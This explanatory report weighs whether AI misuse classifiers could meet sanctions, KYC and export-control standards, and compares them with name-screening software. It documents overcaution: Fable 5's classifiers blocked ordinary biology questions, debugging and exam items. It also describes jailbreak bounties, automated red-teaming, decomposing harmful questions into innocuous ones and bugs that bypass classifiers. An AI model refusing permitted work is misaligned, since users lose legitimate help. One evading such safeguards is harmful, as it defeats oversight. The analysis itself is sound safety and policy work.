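# Can AI misuse classifiers satisfy the legal standards for controlling access to dangerous capabilities?

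## What is a misuse classifier, and what does the law mean by an adequate control?

A misuse classifier is a model that scores a request to an AI system, the system's answer, or a whole exchange for likely harmful use. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their main models to stop or catch people who want help with weapons, cyberattacks and similar harms. Governments have controlled access to dangerous or forbidden things for much longer, through economic sanctions, know-your-customer (KYC) rules for banks, and export controls. Companies subject to those laws already know roughly what regulators expect when a forbidden customer or shipment gets past their controls. Whether a classifier could meet the same expectations depends on what it measures and which of several meanings of "adequate" applies.

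OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might type this before patching a product, but so might someone who has stolen the code and wants to break into the systems that run it. The only word in the request that bears on authorization is "my", which anyone could type.

Human experts run into the same problem. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), three security experts labeled real requests from a public forum, and one of their three labels was "ambiguous", for requests with dual-use capabilities or unclear authorization. The AI developer Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Penetration testing and exploit development are high-risk dual use. Anthropic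 says legitimate work in this category differs from harmful work in who is doing it and under what authorization. Finding vulnerabilities is low-risk if other widely available models can already find the flaws, and high-risk if only a stronger model would. So the right category for "find vulnerabilities in my code" depends partly on how well hidden the flaws are, which may be unknown when the request arrives.

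A classifier that reads only the text can therefore estimate which kind of person is asking, and no more than that.

### From text to a score, and from a score to a decision

Developers begin with written rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "constitution", a set of rules that separate safeguarded content from allowed content. The company creates training examples from those rules and uses them to train a smaller AI system, the classifier, to tell the two apart.

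Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe in detail how one such system arrives at a score. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are short chunks of words, and computes a long list of internal numbers for each token. The cheapest classifier in the system, called a linear probe, multiplies each of these numbers by a weight it learned in training, adds up the results with a constant, and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

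p = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of internal numbers, w the learned weights, b the constant, and σ an S-shaped function that sends large negative totals close to 0 and large positive totals close to 1. p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The system recomputes p as the answer gets longer, and averages over neighboring tokens so that one odd word doesn't get a whole conversation flagged as harmful.

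A threshold is the score at which the system acts, and this system has two. When the probe's score passes the first threshold, the exchange goes to a larger and slower classifier, which happened to about 5.5% of real traffic in a month-long trial. If a weighted combination of the two classifiers' outputs then passes the second threshold, the system refuses.

Mathematics alone does not determine where a threshold belongs. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a teaching page on machine learning, gives the example of two emails that a spam filter scores at 0.99 and 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5 the filter treats both as spam, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the first. Raising the threshold reduces the number of legitimate emails wrongly treated as spam but lets more spam through. In several of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues first fixed how often ordinary users would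 be refused, by setting the thresholds so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then measured how much misuse got through. A regulator would more naturally first decide how much misuse to allow through, and then measure how often ordinary users were refused.

Classifiers also differ in what happens when a score crosses the threshold. A blocking classifier stops or reroutes the answer as the model produces it. On Fable 5, for example, a biology request that triggers the classifier goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. A monitoring classifier flags activity for later review or account action. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, a GPT-4-era overview, makes the same distinction and gives the example of a user who repeatedly trips a filter and then receives a warning, reduced access or a ban. Such monitoring can limit the user's next attempt,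 but it acts after the first answer has been delivered, which is too late if delivering that answer was itself the violation.

### Counting the errors

Suppose that 10,000 requests reach a blocking classifier and 100 of them are misuse. The numbers in this example are invented, and they are probably much more favorable to the classifier than real traffic would be.

| | Misuse | Legitimate | Total |
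|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 90 (true positives) | 198 (false positives) | 288 |
| Let through | 10 (false negatives) | 9,702 (true negatives) | 9,712 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false positive is a legitimate request that the classifier blocks or flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. This classifier misses 10 of 100 harmful requests, a false negative rate of 10%, and blocks 198 of 9,900 legitimate ones, a false positive rate of 2%. The base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful, is 1%.

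Precision is the share of blocked requests that really were misuse: 90 out of 288, or about 31%. More than two thirds of the people this classifier stops have done nothing wrong, even though it errs on only one legitimate request in fifty. The reason is the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the share of misuse the classifier catches, and f the false positive rate, then

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

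If misuse is ten times rarer and the classifier is unchanged, precision drops to about 4%. This problem gets much worse at the scale of a large AI service.

Overall accuracy, which Google defines as the proportion of all classifications that were correct, is close to useless here because a classifier that blocked nothing would be 99% accurate, compared with 97.9% for the classifier in the table.

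Developers also make some of these errors on purpose. Anthropic blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin, to miss fewer harmful ones. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. In August 2026 it narrowed the margin by rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier. Retraining changes the scores the classifier assigns to requests, which moving the threshold would not do.

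A developer usually decides what counts as "really misuse" by applying its own policy. Anthropic defines a false positive in biology as the classifier flagging content outside the policy's scope, and a false negative as missing content inside it. Professional virology is inside the scope. If the classifier blocks a vaccine researcher's ordinary work question, it has worked as intended and made no error under Anthropic's definition, although the block is a false positive under the plain definition above. A published error rate can thus measure agreement with a content policy without measuring how often the classifier correctly judged whether someone was misusing the model.

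### Four meanings of "adequate"

Lawyers and engineers can both call a control adequate and mean quite different things by it.

In the most demanding sense, an adequate control prevents every violation. Under strict liability, a company is liable for a violation even if it did not know about it and took care to avoid it. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that administers economic sanctions, may impose civil penalties on this basis. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) states the basic requirement as not violating its programs, and says that in many cases a US person may be liable without any reason to know that a dealing was prohibited. If each of the ten misses in the table were a prohibited dealing, there would be ten violations, regardless of the ninety catches. Even a single miss would be a violation, so no miss rate above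 zero would be adequate in this sense.

The ninety catches do matter to the penalty, because a control can be adequate in the sense that it earns leniency after a violation. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) list the adequacy of a company's risk-based compliance program among the factors OFAC weighs in deciding how to respond. OFAC clarified this point after banks and trade groups complained that it seemed to be moving away from risk-based compliance. Its later framework for such programs adds that an effective program may also count when OFAC decides whether a case is "egregious". According to the same framework, OFAC's regulations do not require a formal program. Companies build one because it makes violations less likely and lowers the penalties for those that still happen.

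Other laws set a program standard, which requires a company to run a reasonably designed compliance program. Regulators judge the program by its design and operation instead of by a single miss. A company can therefore comply even though a bad customer got through. It can also be in breach when none did, if it never tested the software or recorded why it chose the threshold. Under a program standard, ten misses in a hundred are evidence about the program, and a regulator would want to know how the company found them and what it did next. OFAC's framework, which is only advice under sanctions law, gives a fair idea of what such a regulator looks for. It says a company should calibrate its software to its own risks and test it routinely.

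Finally, an agency can make a control a condition of a permission. OFAC licenses otherwise forbidden transactions if the user meets the stated terms, and a "license exception" in export control allows certain exports without a license under stated conditions. A control is then adequate if it does what the condition requires, and the drafter can require a particular test, a particular record or, in principle, a particular number. In a similar case involving AI, the US government made a classifier fix part of restoring access to Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so meeting such a condition can make a classifier worse by another measure.

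Alongside these meanings, the law has a knowledge standard, which concerns when a rule applies. Some prohibitions bind a company only if it knew, or had reason to know, a fact such as what the buyer would do with the goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls on dual-use items, defines knowledge broadly. The definition includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, which BIS infers from conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of them. The standard targets willful blindness, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, and has been part of the export regulations since 1996.

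Under a knowledge standard, running a classifier can help or hurt a company's legal position. A company that looks for misuse and acts on what it finds is hard to call willfully blind. But a classifier's output is a probability. If a monitoring classifier scores an account at 0.9 for weeks and nobody acts, the log begins to look like evidence that the company ignored a high probability of misuse. The BIS definition contains no number, and it does not settle whether a score that no employee read amounts to awareness by the firm. A developer that monitors but doesn't follow up may be worse off than one with a cruder tool and a diligent reviewer.

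The importance of each meaning varies by body of law. In sanctions screening, where companies check customers and transactions against prohibited parties and places, a control matters first for preventing violations, under strict liability, and second for earning leniency. License terms govern whatever OFAC has specifically allowed. KYC rules, which require a bank to verify a customer's identity and risk, mainly set a program standard. Export controls depend mainly on license conditions and the knowledge standard, and BIS (2024) also allows significant mitigating factors to lower a penalty.

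### Content on one side, people on the other

The main problem is that a misuse classifier scores content, while these laws mostly depend on who a person is, where they are and what they intend. A person on a sanctions list who asks for help with a cover letter will get a harm score near zero, yet US companies generally may not deal with that person unless an exemption or a license applies. A penetration tester may get a score near one for work that a client is paying for under a signed contract. Improving the classifier's ability to score content would only move these scores closer to zero and one.

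Sanctions screening software also makes errors, and OFAC describes it as the most common internal control that organizations use. This offers only limited support for misuse classifiers, because screening alerts are easier to check. Screening software compares a name or a place with a list, and when it raises an alert, a human can usually check a birth date or an identity document to find out whether the customer is the listed person. A misuse classifier has no list of forbidden questions to compare "find vulnerabilities in my code" with, and a reviewer who rereads the request learns nothing new about who sent it.

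Users can supply context for a request, but they can also make it up. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that this makes safety systems easy to deceive when they infer a request's circumstances from its text. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful question into a series of ordinary technical ones, each of which a developer would have to answer to stay useful to honest customers. Wybitul proposes that a classifier decide only which risk category an answer belongs to, such as advanced virology, and that a separate check establish whether the user holds the credentials for that category, for example a confirmed affiliation with a research institution.

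Developers have been moving toward checking who the user is. OpenAI says that defenders vetted for its Trusted Access program meet fewer classifier-based refusals, and Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit access to known good actors. Both companies in effect concede that the text of a request isn't enough to decide whether to allow it. Identity checks bring a classifier much closer to sanctions and KYC rules, which focus on who the customer is. They show less about intent, since a verified security researcher can still attack a system without permission, and OpenAI still holds its trusted users to the same usage policies as everyone else.

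## How accurate are misuse classifiers, and what do the published figures measure?

Even with perfect identity checks, a developer would still need its classifier to sort content correctly. Developers have published many figures on classifier performance, some of which look very good, but most measure either how often a classifier interrupts users or how much effort it takes to break one. Figures for the share of real misuse that gets through, which a regulator would probably ask for first, are much harder to find.

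### How the current design works

The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers came out in 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues described its successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, in January 2026. Both target requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training starts from the written constitution. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Anthropic has its model Claude write many made-up requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. It then translates some into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic also adds harmless queries from a contractor so that the classifier learns not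 to flag such queries.

Made-up training data is useful because real requests for weapons help are presumably rare, but it means the classifier has learned from examples of misuse that Anthropic and Claude generated. Cunningham and colleagues say that training data closer to real traffic might improve the system.

The 2025 version used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. Some exchanges are recognizably harmful only when the two are read together, so the new version has a single "exchange classifier". It scores the prompt first and then keeps scoring the answer as the model writes it, with the prompt as context. This worked better but used 50% more computing power.

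To reduce computation, the designers put a lightweight first stage in front of the exchange classifier. A false alarm there uses some extra computation but doesn't lead to a refusal by itself, so the designers can set that stage's threshold low.

In the final version, the first stage is the linear probe from the previous section, which requires very little extra computation because the main model already computes the probe's inputs, called activations. For a mid-sized open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

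Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to score answers that are still unfinished. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences. If training penalized every low score in a harmful exchange, the probe would learn to flag harmless openings. The designers therefore weight the penalty at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

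where z_t is the probe's raw score at that token, averaged over its neighbors, and the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange. High-scoring tokens dominate the penalty and low-scoring ones barely count. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs it a lot.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the two raw scores:

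z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

The combination helps because a probe and a separate classifier make more independent errors than two separate classifiers do.

OpenAI also uses two stages, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The first only determines whether content belongs to a high-harm topic such as biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines the content that does. A topic filter like this will escalate many homework questions, so the share of traffic it escalates can't be compared with the share that a misuse detector escalates.

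### What the 2026 paper measured

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, starting with their own implementation of the 2025 design.

| System | Refusals on production traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 red-team queries | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 0.073% | 0.01871 (13 in 695,000) | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 0.00885 (2 in 226,000) | 150 |
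| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 0.00878 (5 in 569,000) | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 0.00505 (1 in 198,000) | 3.5 |

The reduction in compute is the least ambiguous result here. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run the model Claude Opus 4.0.

The refusal figure for the final system comes from a "shadow deployment" on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored queries and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The system would have refused 0.05% of all queries. The paper defines this figure as the share of all queries refused and doesn't report sorting them into harmful and harmless, although Anthropic's summary calls it a refusal rate "on harmless queries". If nearly all traffic is harmless, 0.05% is a rough ceiling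 on the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless queries refused.

The summary also describes the result as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, about 19 in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. The probe may be part of the reason, since it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

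The vulnerability column comes from red-teaming, in which people attack a system with the developer's permission to find its weak points. Anthropic gave red-teamers eight forbidden questions and paid up to $35,000 for a strategy that got detailed answers. A language model graded each answer against a checklist, and an answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. A strategy that got harmful answers to more than five questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Over an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts against the final system, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. Nobody found a strategy that worked on all eight.

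The rate of 0.005 per thousand is a useful measure of how hard the system is to break, but it isn't a false negative rate, so it doesn't mean that one harmful request in 200,000 gets through. It counts successful strategies, and someone who has found one can reuse it until the developer fixes the flaw. It excludes any strategy that extracted detailed answers to five questions or fewer. The 198,000 attempts also include whatever active red-teamers typed while developing an attack.

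The ranking of the systems could also easily change because it is based on so few vulnerabilities. A second vulnerability in the final system would have doubled its rate to about 0.01 per thousand, worse than two of the three earlier versions. The tests also differed from one another. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions partway through the series, raised the top reward, and paired the classifiers with different models, although Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of model matters little.

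A result of "no universal jailbreak found" also depends on who did the testing. Participants in the bounty program found none for the two-stage cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the program found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

One test in the paper comes closer to measuring a false negative rate. It used about 7,000 saved red-teaming exchanges from people whose attacks were not in the training data. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. Cunningham and colleagues warn that this method may underestimate the success rate because it counts an attack as stopped even if the classifier fires only near the end of the answer.

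A classifier can also score well on such a test and still fail in a product. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks, because a misconfigured system may bypass even a perfect classifier. A regulator would care about the error rate of the whole system, including errors caused by bugs.

The 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the first classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Red-teamers had spent more than 3,000 hours on an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused too many harmless queries to be practical. In a week-long public demonstration of the first classifiers, 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to jailbreak them. Four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one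 of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak.

### Fable 5 in use

Fable 5's classifiers extend this design to more subjects. At launch in June 2026, they covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier fired, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model quickly.

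Anthropic made the safety margin larger than in any of its earlier launches. According to Anthropic, the margin also buffers against jailbreaks, because an attack that gets slightly past the classifier may unlock only requests that were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic says the bypass that led to the model's temporary withdrawal in June was of this minor kind. Deciding whether a miss was serious takes judgment, and in this case Anthropic was judging its own product.

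Counting errors also depends on the four categories of cyber use introduced earlier. Anthropic gives examples of each and describes the intended treatment.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, exfiltration of stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until better access controls exist |
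| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, patching known flaws, analyzing logs | Allow |

It's easy to define a false negative in the first two rows and a false positive in the last row. Errors are harder to define in the third row because, if Anthropic intends to allow many of these requests and block a large fraction of them, there's often no right answer for a single request. An error rate for that category would therefore mean very little.

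The biology block at launch was much less selective. Journalists at Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to a weaker model, though the original model soon answered it normally. After the August update, Anthropic measured about 85% fewer biology fallbacks across its products, with the largest drops for everyday health questions, coursework and clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

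The 85% figure is a reduction from a starting number that Anthropic's announcement doesn't give. The figure also doesn't measure how many harmful requests the narrower classifier misses. Anthropic verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring, but "generally" doesn't specify how often.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, does report a catch rate for cybersecurity. The measure is recall, the share of harmful examples that the classifiers flag, and Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test, so their false negative rate on those examples is about zero. This is good evidence that the classifiers recognize the kinds of misuse Anthropic included in the test. But a saturated test can't measure how they would do on harder examples, and Anthropic describes jailbreaking these safeguards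 as extremely difficult but not impossible.

The same system card compares how often different models' classifiers block legitimate work. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from two older models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, and checked which of them each classifier would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though more than those of the less capable Opus 5. This is closer to a true false positive rate than the 0.05% figure, because a model first judged which sessions were legitimate. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a blog post for the software vendor Waxell, reports the improvement as about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the November model still has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology.

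Outside testers have also attacked Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window. Another outside partner sent single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These results are compatible because the partner used only single messages and known techniques, while the institute's skilled testers worked over longer exchanges.

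### How often outsiders found harmless requests blocked

Several organizations inadvertently measured false positives on Fable 5 while testing its abilities. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected their results from around the launch. Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the model reportedly refused about 35% of tasks. Vals AI found that it refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

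Vals AI also scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. If both scores describe the same run, Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of all the questions after Fable 5 had refused them, so Fable 5 refused at least that share. The score on the overall Vals index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the classifier would have affected a business user much less than a biology student.

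An anonymous test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried to measure errors directly with 120 multiple-choice questions from a public exam collection, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 of them, or 36%. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine, but none in mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security. Opus 4.8, the control, answered all 120.

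The 36% figure depends almost entirely on which subjects the author chose. It would have been zero with only mathematics questions and 100% with only high-school biology questions. The results for individual subjects are more informative, although each is based on only 15 questions, and the author took the first 15 instead of a random sample. These results are consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology.

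The zero in computer security seems to contradict Vals AI's figure of nearly 100%. The anonymous author suggests that the classifier may target code and operations rather than concepts, which would explain the difference if Vals AI's questions were more practical. Anthropic's categories support this suggestion, since they list education and widely known security practices as benign uses.

After the model returned in July, 9 of 12 debugging tasks run by the benchmark project BridgeMind were rerouted to Opus 4.8, according to the blog Rentier Digital. Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use, so these would be false positives even under its own policy. Twelve tasks are too few to show much about ordinary traffic.

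These outside measurements describe the classifiers only as they were when tested. Anthropic can retune a classifier without changing the model's name, and has done so for both biology and cybersecurity.

### Percentages of different things

Fable 5's "less than 5%" looks up to a hundred times worse than the 0.05% in the paper. Part of the gap comes from the unit. A session can contain many queries, and a single fallback is enough for the whole session to count. If each query independently has a probability p of triggering the classifier, the share of sessions with at least one trigger is

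1 − (1 − p)^n

where n is the number of queries in a session. With p at 0.05% and 100 queries per session, this comes to 4.9%. Real triggers aren't independent, because someone studying biology will set off the classifier repeatedly while someone writing poetry never will. Fable 5's classifiers also covered far more subjects than the weapons classifiers in the paper. The formula can't convert one figure into the other, but it shows how much the choice of unit can do by itself.

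Anthropic estimated that a separate restriction, on using Fable 5 for frontier AI development, would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). AI researchers were furious anyway, partly because the restriction was invisible at first and partly because a small share of all traffic can be a large share of one profession's work.

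| Published figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% (Cunningham and colleagues) | Queries the classifier would refuse | All queries to one model in a month |
| 0.005 per 1,000 (Cunningham and colleagues) | Attack strategies that work on more than five of eight questions | Queries by active red-teamers |
| 1.4% (Cunningham and colleagues) | Successful attacks on the best probe | About 7,000 saved red-teaming exchanges |
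| 4.4% (Anthropic, 2025) | Successful jailbreaks | 10,000 synthetic attack prompts |
| Less than 5% (Anthropic, June 2026) | Sessions with a fallback | All Fable 5 sessions |
| 0.03% (Goldman) | Traffic affected by limits on AI development | All traffic, as estimated before release |
| 85% (Anthropic, August 2026) | Reduction in biology fallbacks | Biology fallbacks before the update |
| 8% (Artificial Analysis) | Tasks with a fallback | Tasks in one benchmark index |
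| 36% (anonymous test) | Blocked exam questions | 120 questions from eight chosen subjects |

If a contract or regulation required "an error rate below 1%" without naming the unit, the developer could choose the unit. Fable 5 at launch would probably have passed if the rule counted AI-development limits as a share of all traffic, and failed badly if it counted blocked biology questions.

### The missing false negative rate

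The false negative rate on real misuse is the number of harmful requests that got through, divided by all the harmful requests that real users made. Neither number appears in the figures above. Refusal rates can't supply them. In the notation of the previous section, where b is the base rate, r the share of misuse that the classifier catches and f the false positive rate,

share of traffic refused = b × r + (1 − b) × f

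The published 0.05% is the share of all queries refused, which doesn't show how much misuse the classifier catches. Suppose, for illustration, that one query in 10,000 is misuse. A classifier that catches 90% of misuse and wrongly refuses 0.041% of legitimate queries would refuse 0.05% of all queries. So would a classifier that catches 10% of misuse and wrongly refuses 0.049% of legitimate queries. In a million queries, the first would let through 10 harmful ones and the second 90.

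Red-teaming measures misses directly, but it differs from real attacks in some ways that overstate how often classifiers miss and in others that understate it. After its 2025 demonstration, Anthropic pointed out that participants had an automatic grader that told them when an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to test the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, while in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed weaknesses. On the other hand, a state weapons program can spend far more than a bounty hunter competing for $35,000, and it can keep a working jailbreak secret.

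An alternative is to search real traffic for misuse that the classifier missed, but this requires another way of recognizing misuse. When Anthropic evaluated Fable 5.1, it examined real requests that asked the model to find software vulnerabilities. However, it sampled them from traffic its monitoring probes had selected, and a language model did the grading. The sample presumably left out any misuse that the probes missed.

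*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reporting a miss rate for conversations with Fable 5. It describes a monitoring classifier in which Claude receives a short instruction after each response to assess the conversation for harm and give it a priority for human review. At a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

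So the method missed 22% of what the stronger classifier flagged. Misuse that the stronger classifier missed isn't counted as an error for either of them. If the stronger classifier finds only half of all misuse, catching 78% of that half could mean catching as little as 39% of the total. The comparison also treats the stronger classifier's false alarms as real misuse, which could make the method look worse than it is.

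Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified. This is direct evidence of false negatives in real use, in a system with several layers of safeguards. The false-negative rate can't be calculated without a total for all misuse.

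## What does sanctions law expect of screening software that sometimes misses?

Companies that screen for sanctions have long dealt with missed cases. Their software is probably the closest existing example of a fallible classifier operating under strict liability. OFAC and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, have published detailed accounts of failures that show which failures they punish and which they forgive.

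### How the software matches names

US persons generally may not deal with anyone on OFAC's main list, the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). Software that looked only for exact matches would miss names with typing errors or alternative spellings, so screening tools use fuzzy matching. They score how similar a name is to one on the list and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold.

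OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a help page for the agency's free public search, names two methods: Jaro-Winkler, which compares letters, and Soundex, which compares sounds. The spellings "rafiq" and "rafik", an example from Salv's *Sample screening hit*, a software vendor's help page, show how they work. Jaro-Winkler starts with

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

where a and b are the lengths of the two names, m is the number of letters they share in roughly the same place, and t measures how many of those are out of order. Here a and b are 5, m is 4 and t is 0, so J is 0.867. The method then adds a bonus for identical opening letters, up to four of them:

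JW = J + 0.1 × L × (1 − J) = 0.867 + 0.1 × 4 × 0.133 = 0.92

where L is the number of identical opening letters. Soundex keeps the first letter and turns later consonants into digits, giving similar-sounding consonants the same digit. Q and K share a digit, so both spellings become R120. Salv combines the two methods and arrives at 0.9232.

Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, the documentation for another screening product, says most customers set the threshold at 80%. At that setting "rafiq" would trigger an alert for a listed "rafik", but at 95% it wouldn't. The same arithmetic also gives 0.92 to "Maria" and "Mario", which are different names but share a Soundex code. Any threshold on these scores that is low enough to match the two spellings of Rafik will therefore also match Maria with Mario.

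A person therefore has to review the alerts. Under OFAC's instructions, an alert is not a valid match if only one of several names matches, such as the surname. If more of the name matches, the reviewer compares details such as birth date, nationality and passport number with the list entry, and collects more information if too much is missing.

Companies can also keep a "false hit list" of people they have already cleared, so that the software stops raising alerts about them. OFAC's 2015 *False Hit Lists Guidance* calls this common and legitimate but says companies should review the lists, and suggests doing so when, for example, a customer's ownership or business activity changes. An AI developer that exempts vetted customers from some refusals is doing something similar, and would also need a way to notice when those customers change.

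### How OFAC prices a miss

Under strict liability, a miss that leads to a prohibited dealing is a violation. OFAC then consults its Enforcement Guidelines to decide how to respond, and a civil penalty is only one option. If OFAC seeks a penalty, the starting amount depends on whether the case is "egregious" (particularly serious) and whether the company voluntarily disclosed the violation.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's law firm summary, *Export and Sanctions Penalties Increased*, sets out the four combinations. The bracketed amounts are for a single $50 order that reached a sanctioned buyer. They are based on the $377,700 maximum penalty that OFAC set in January 2025 for violations of the main sanctions statute.

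| | Not egregious | Egregious |
|---|---|---|
| Company disclosed it | Half the transaction's value ($25) | Half the legal maximum ($188,850) |
| Company did not disclose it | A scheduled amount that rises with the transaction's value ($1,000) | The legal maximum ($377,700) |

The penalty for the same missed order can thus start at $25 or at more than $375,000. OFAC then adjusts the amount using its "general factors", which include recklessness, the benefit to the sanctioned party, the company's size and sophistication, its compliance program, the steps it took to fix the problem and its cooperation with OFAC.

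Under this system, companies have a strong reason to look for their own misses, since they can't disclose what they haven't found. The knowledge standard in export control can give them a reason not to look.

OFAC's 2019 *Framework for OFAC Compliance Commitments* describes what it wants from a compliance program in five parts:

- Management commitment: senior managers approve the program and give the compliance staff enough authority and money.
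- Risk assessment: the company works out which customers, products and places could bring it into contact with sanctioned parties.
- Internal controls: written procedures and suitable software identify, stop and report prohibited dealings.
- Testing and auditing: people independent of the activity check whether the controls work.
- Training: relevant employees learn the rules at least once a year.

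When a company discovers a weakness, OFAC expects it to put a compensating control in place immediately and keep it there until it has found and fixed the root cause. For an AI developer that discovers a jailbreak, that might mean blocking a wider range of requests while it retrains the classifier.

The Framework also lists common causes of past violations. *Not as Close to the Vest* (Arnold & Porter, 2019) notes that one is software that failed to catch misspelled names, and that OFAC considers catching them very important because many sanctioned places use alternative spellings.

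### Apple, Amazon and Starling

Apple paid $466,912 in 2019 after its software missed a Slovenian company called SIS. OFAC had added SIS and its majority owner to the SDN List in February 2015 as drug traffickers, and Apple screened its app developers against the new entries the same day. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple said its tool missed the company because it failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list. The suffix is Slovenia's equivalent of "Ltd".

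Under the formula above, the two versions score at most 0.79, just below the common 80% threshold, if the software treats capital and lowercase letters as different characters. Ignoring case raises the score to 0.94, and also removing the periods makes the match perfect. OFAC didn't say which algorithm or threshold Apple used, so this is only an illustration.

The missed match was one of several failures. The address in Apple's records matched the one on the SDN List. Apple also had the owner's full name, but it had recorded him as an "account administrator" and screened only people recorded as "developers". Apple took two years to identify SIS, and then kept paying another company for apps that had belonged to SIS. OFAC found that Apple had shown reckless disregard for sanctions requirements, citing "multiple points of failure", and separately counted the slow response against it.

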